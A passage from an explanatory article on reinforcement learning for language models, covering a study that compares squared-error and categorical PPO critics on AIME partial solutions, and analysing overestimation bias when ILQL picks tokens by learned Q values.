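*Start Classifying* (August 2026) measured critic error directly, again with a verified reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It compared the usual critic, which minimises squared error, with one that spreads probability over 101 possible values between −0.1 and 1.1. Training moves this distribution towards a narrow peak around the target, and PPO uses the distribution's mean as its value estimate.

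The researchers took 7,680 partial solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME and had the model continue each one 256 times. The share of correct answers estimates a partial solution's true value, with a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points. The squared-error critic overestimated partial solutions that would probably fail and underestimated those that would probably succeed. The categorical critic stayed closer to the measured values, and its Brier score, a measure of squared error for probabilities, was 19 per cent lower.

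A critic that can't tell good partial solutions from bad ones will give both a middling estimate, which is too high for the bad ones and too low for the good ones. This error doesn't require maximisation, unlike the overestimation that an actor causes by seeking out high values. A faulty reward model can't explain the error either, because the reward was verified.

The critic's errors change how strongly PPO responds to each outcome. Suppose the model would succeed from some point 10 per cent of the time, but the critic estimates 50 per cent. A success then has an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and a failure has −0.5 instead of −0.1. At the end of training, the average advantages of correct and wrong responses were +0.23 and −0.60 with the squared-error critic, and +0.46 and −0.47 with the categorical critic.

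This balance, which *Start Classifying* presents as a benefit, is not by itself evidence of accuracy, since a critic that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly balanced. PPO also commonly subtracts the batch's average advantage, and then the critic has no effect on the ratio between the two averages, which depends only on the share of tokens in the batch that come from correct responses. The comparison with 256 continuations is much better evidence that the categorical critic was more accurate.

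With the categorical critic, average accuracy over five sets of contest problems rose from 15.9 to 18.7 per cent, and from 15.3 to 17.2 per cent for a smaller model. These experiments used λ = 1, so the critic was only a baseline and its errors should mainly have added variance. Less noisy updates are a plausible reason for the gain, though the study doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. A critic with just two categories, success and failure, averaged 15.5 per cent, so classification alone was not enough to produce the gain.

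### Language models that follow a learned Q function

The original mechanism returns when a language model chooses tokens by their estimated action values. ILQL (implicit language Q-learning), by Snell and colleagues in 2022, adapts IQL to text. It learns Q and V from a fixed dataset and then adjusts the token probabilities p₀ of an ordinary language model:

p(a | s) ∝ p₀(a | s) exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ]

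A smaller τ makes the choice depend more on Q. Suppose many tokens are equally good and equally likely under p₀, and their Q estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The exponential gives more weight to overrated tokens, and the average error of the chosen token is

σ²/τ

With σ = τ = 0.1, the chosen token's estimated value is 0.1 too high on average. Always choosing the highest estimate would make it 0.15 too high with ten such tokens and about 0.42 with 50,000, roughly the size of a language model's vocabulary. In practice p₀ rules out most tokens, leaving far fewer errors to choose from.

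Bootstrapping can again make the bias accumulate. If each target uses the value of a token chosen in this way, each choice adds 0.01, and there is no discount, the estimate at the start of a 200-token response is about 2 too high, which is twice the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. ILQL limits this problem because, like IQL, it builds its targets from tokens in the dataset rather than from the highest estimate over the whole vocabulary. But if its reward comes from a reward model, Q also learns that model's errors, and the formula above steers the text towards them.
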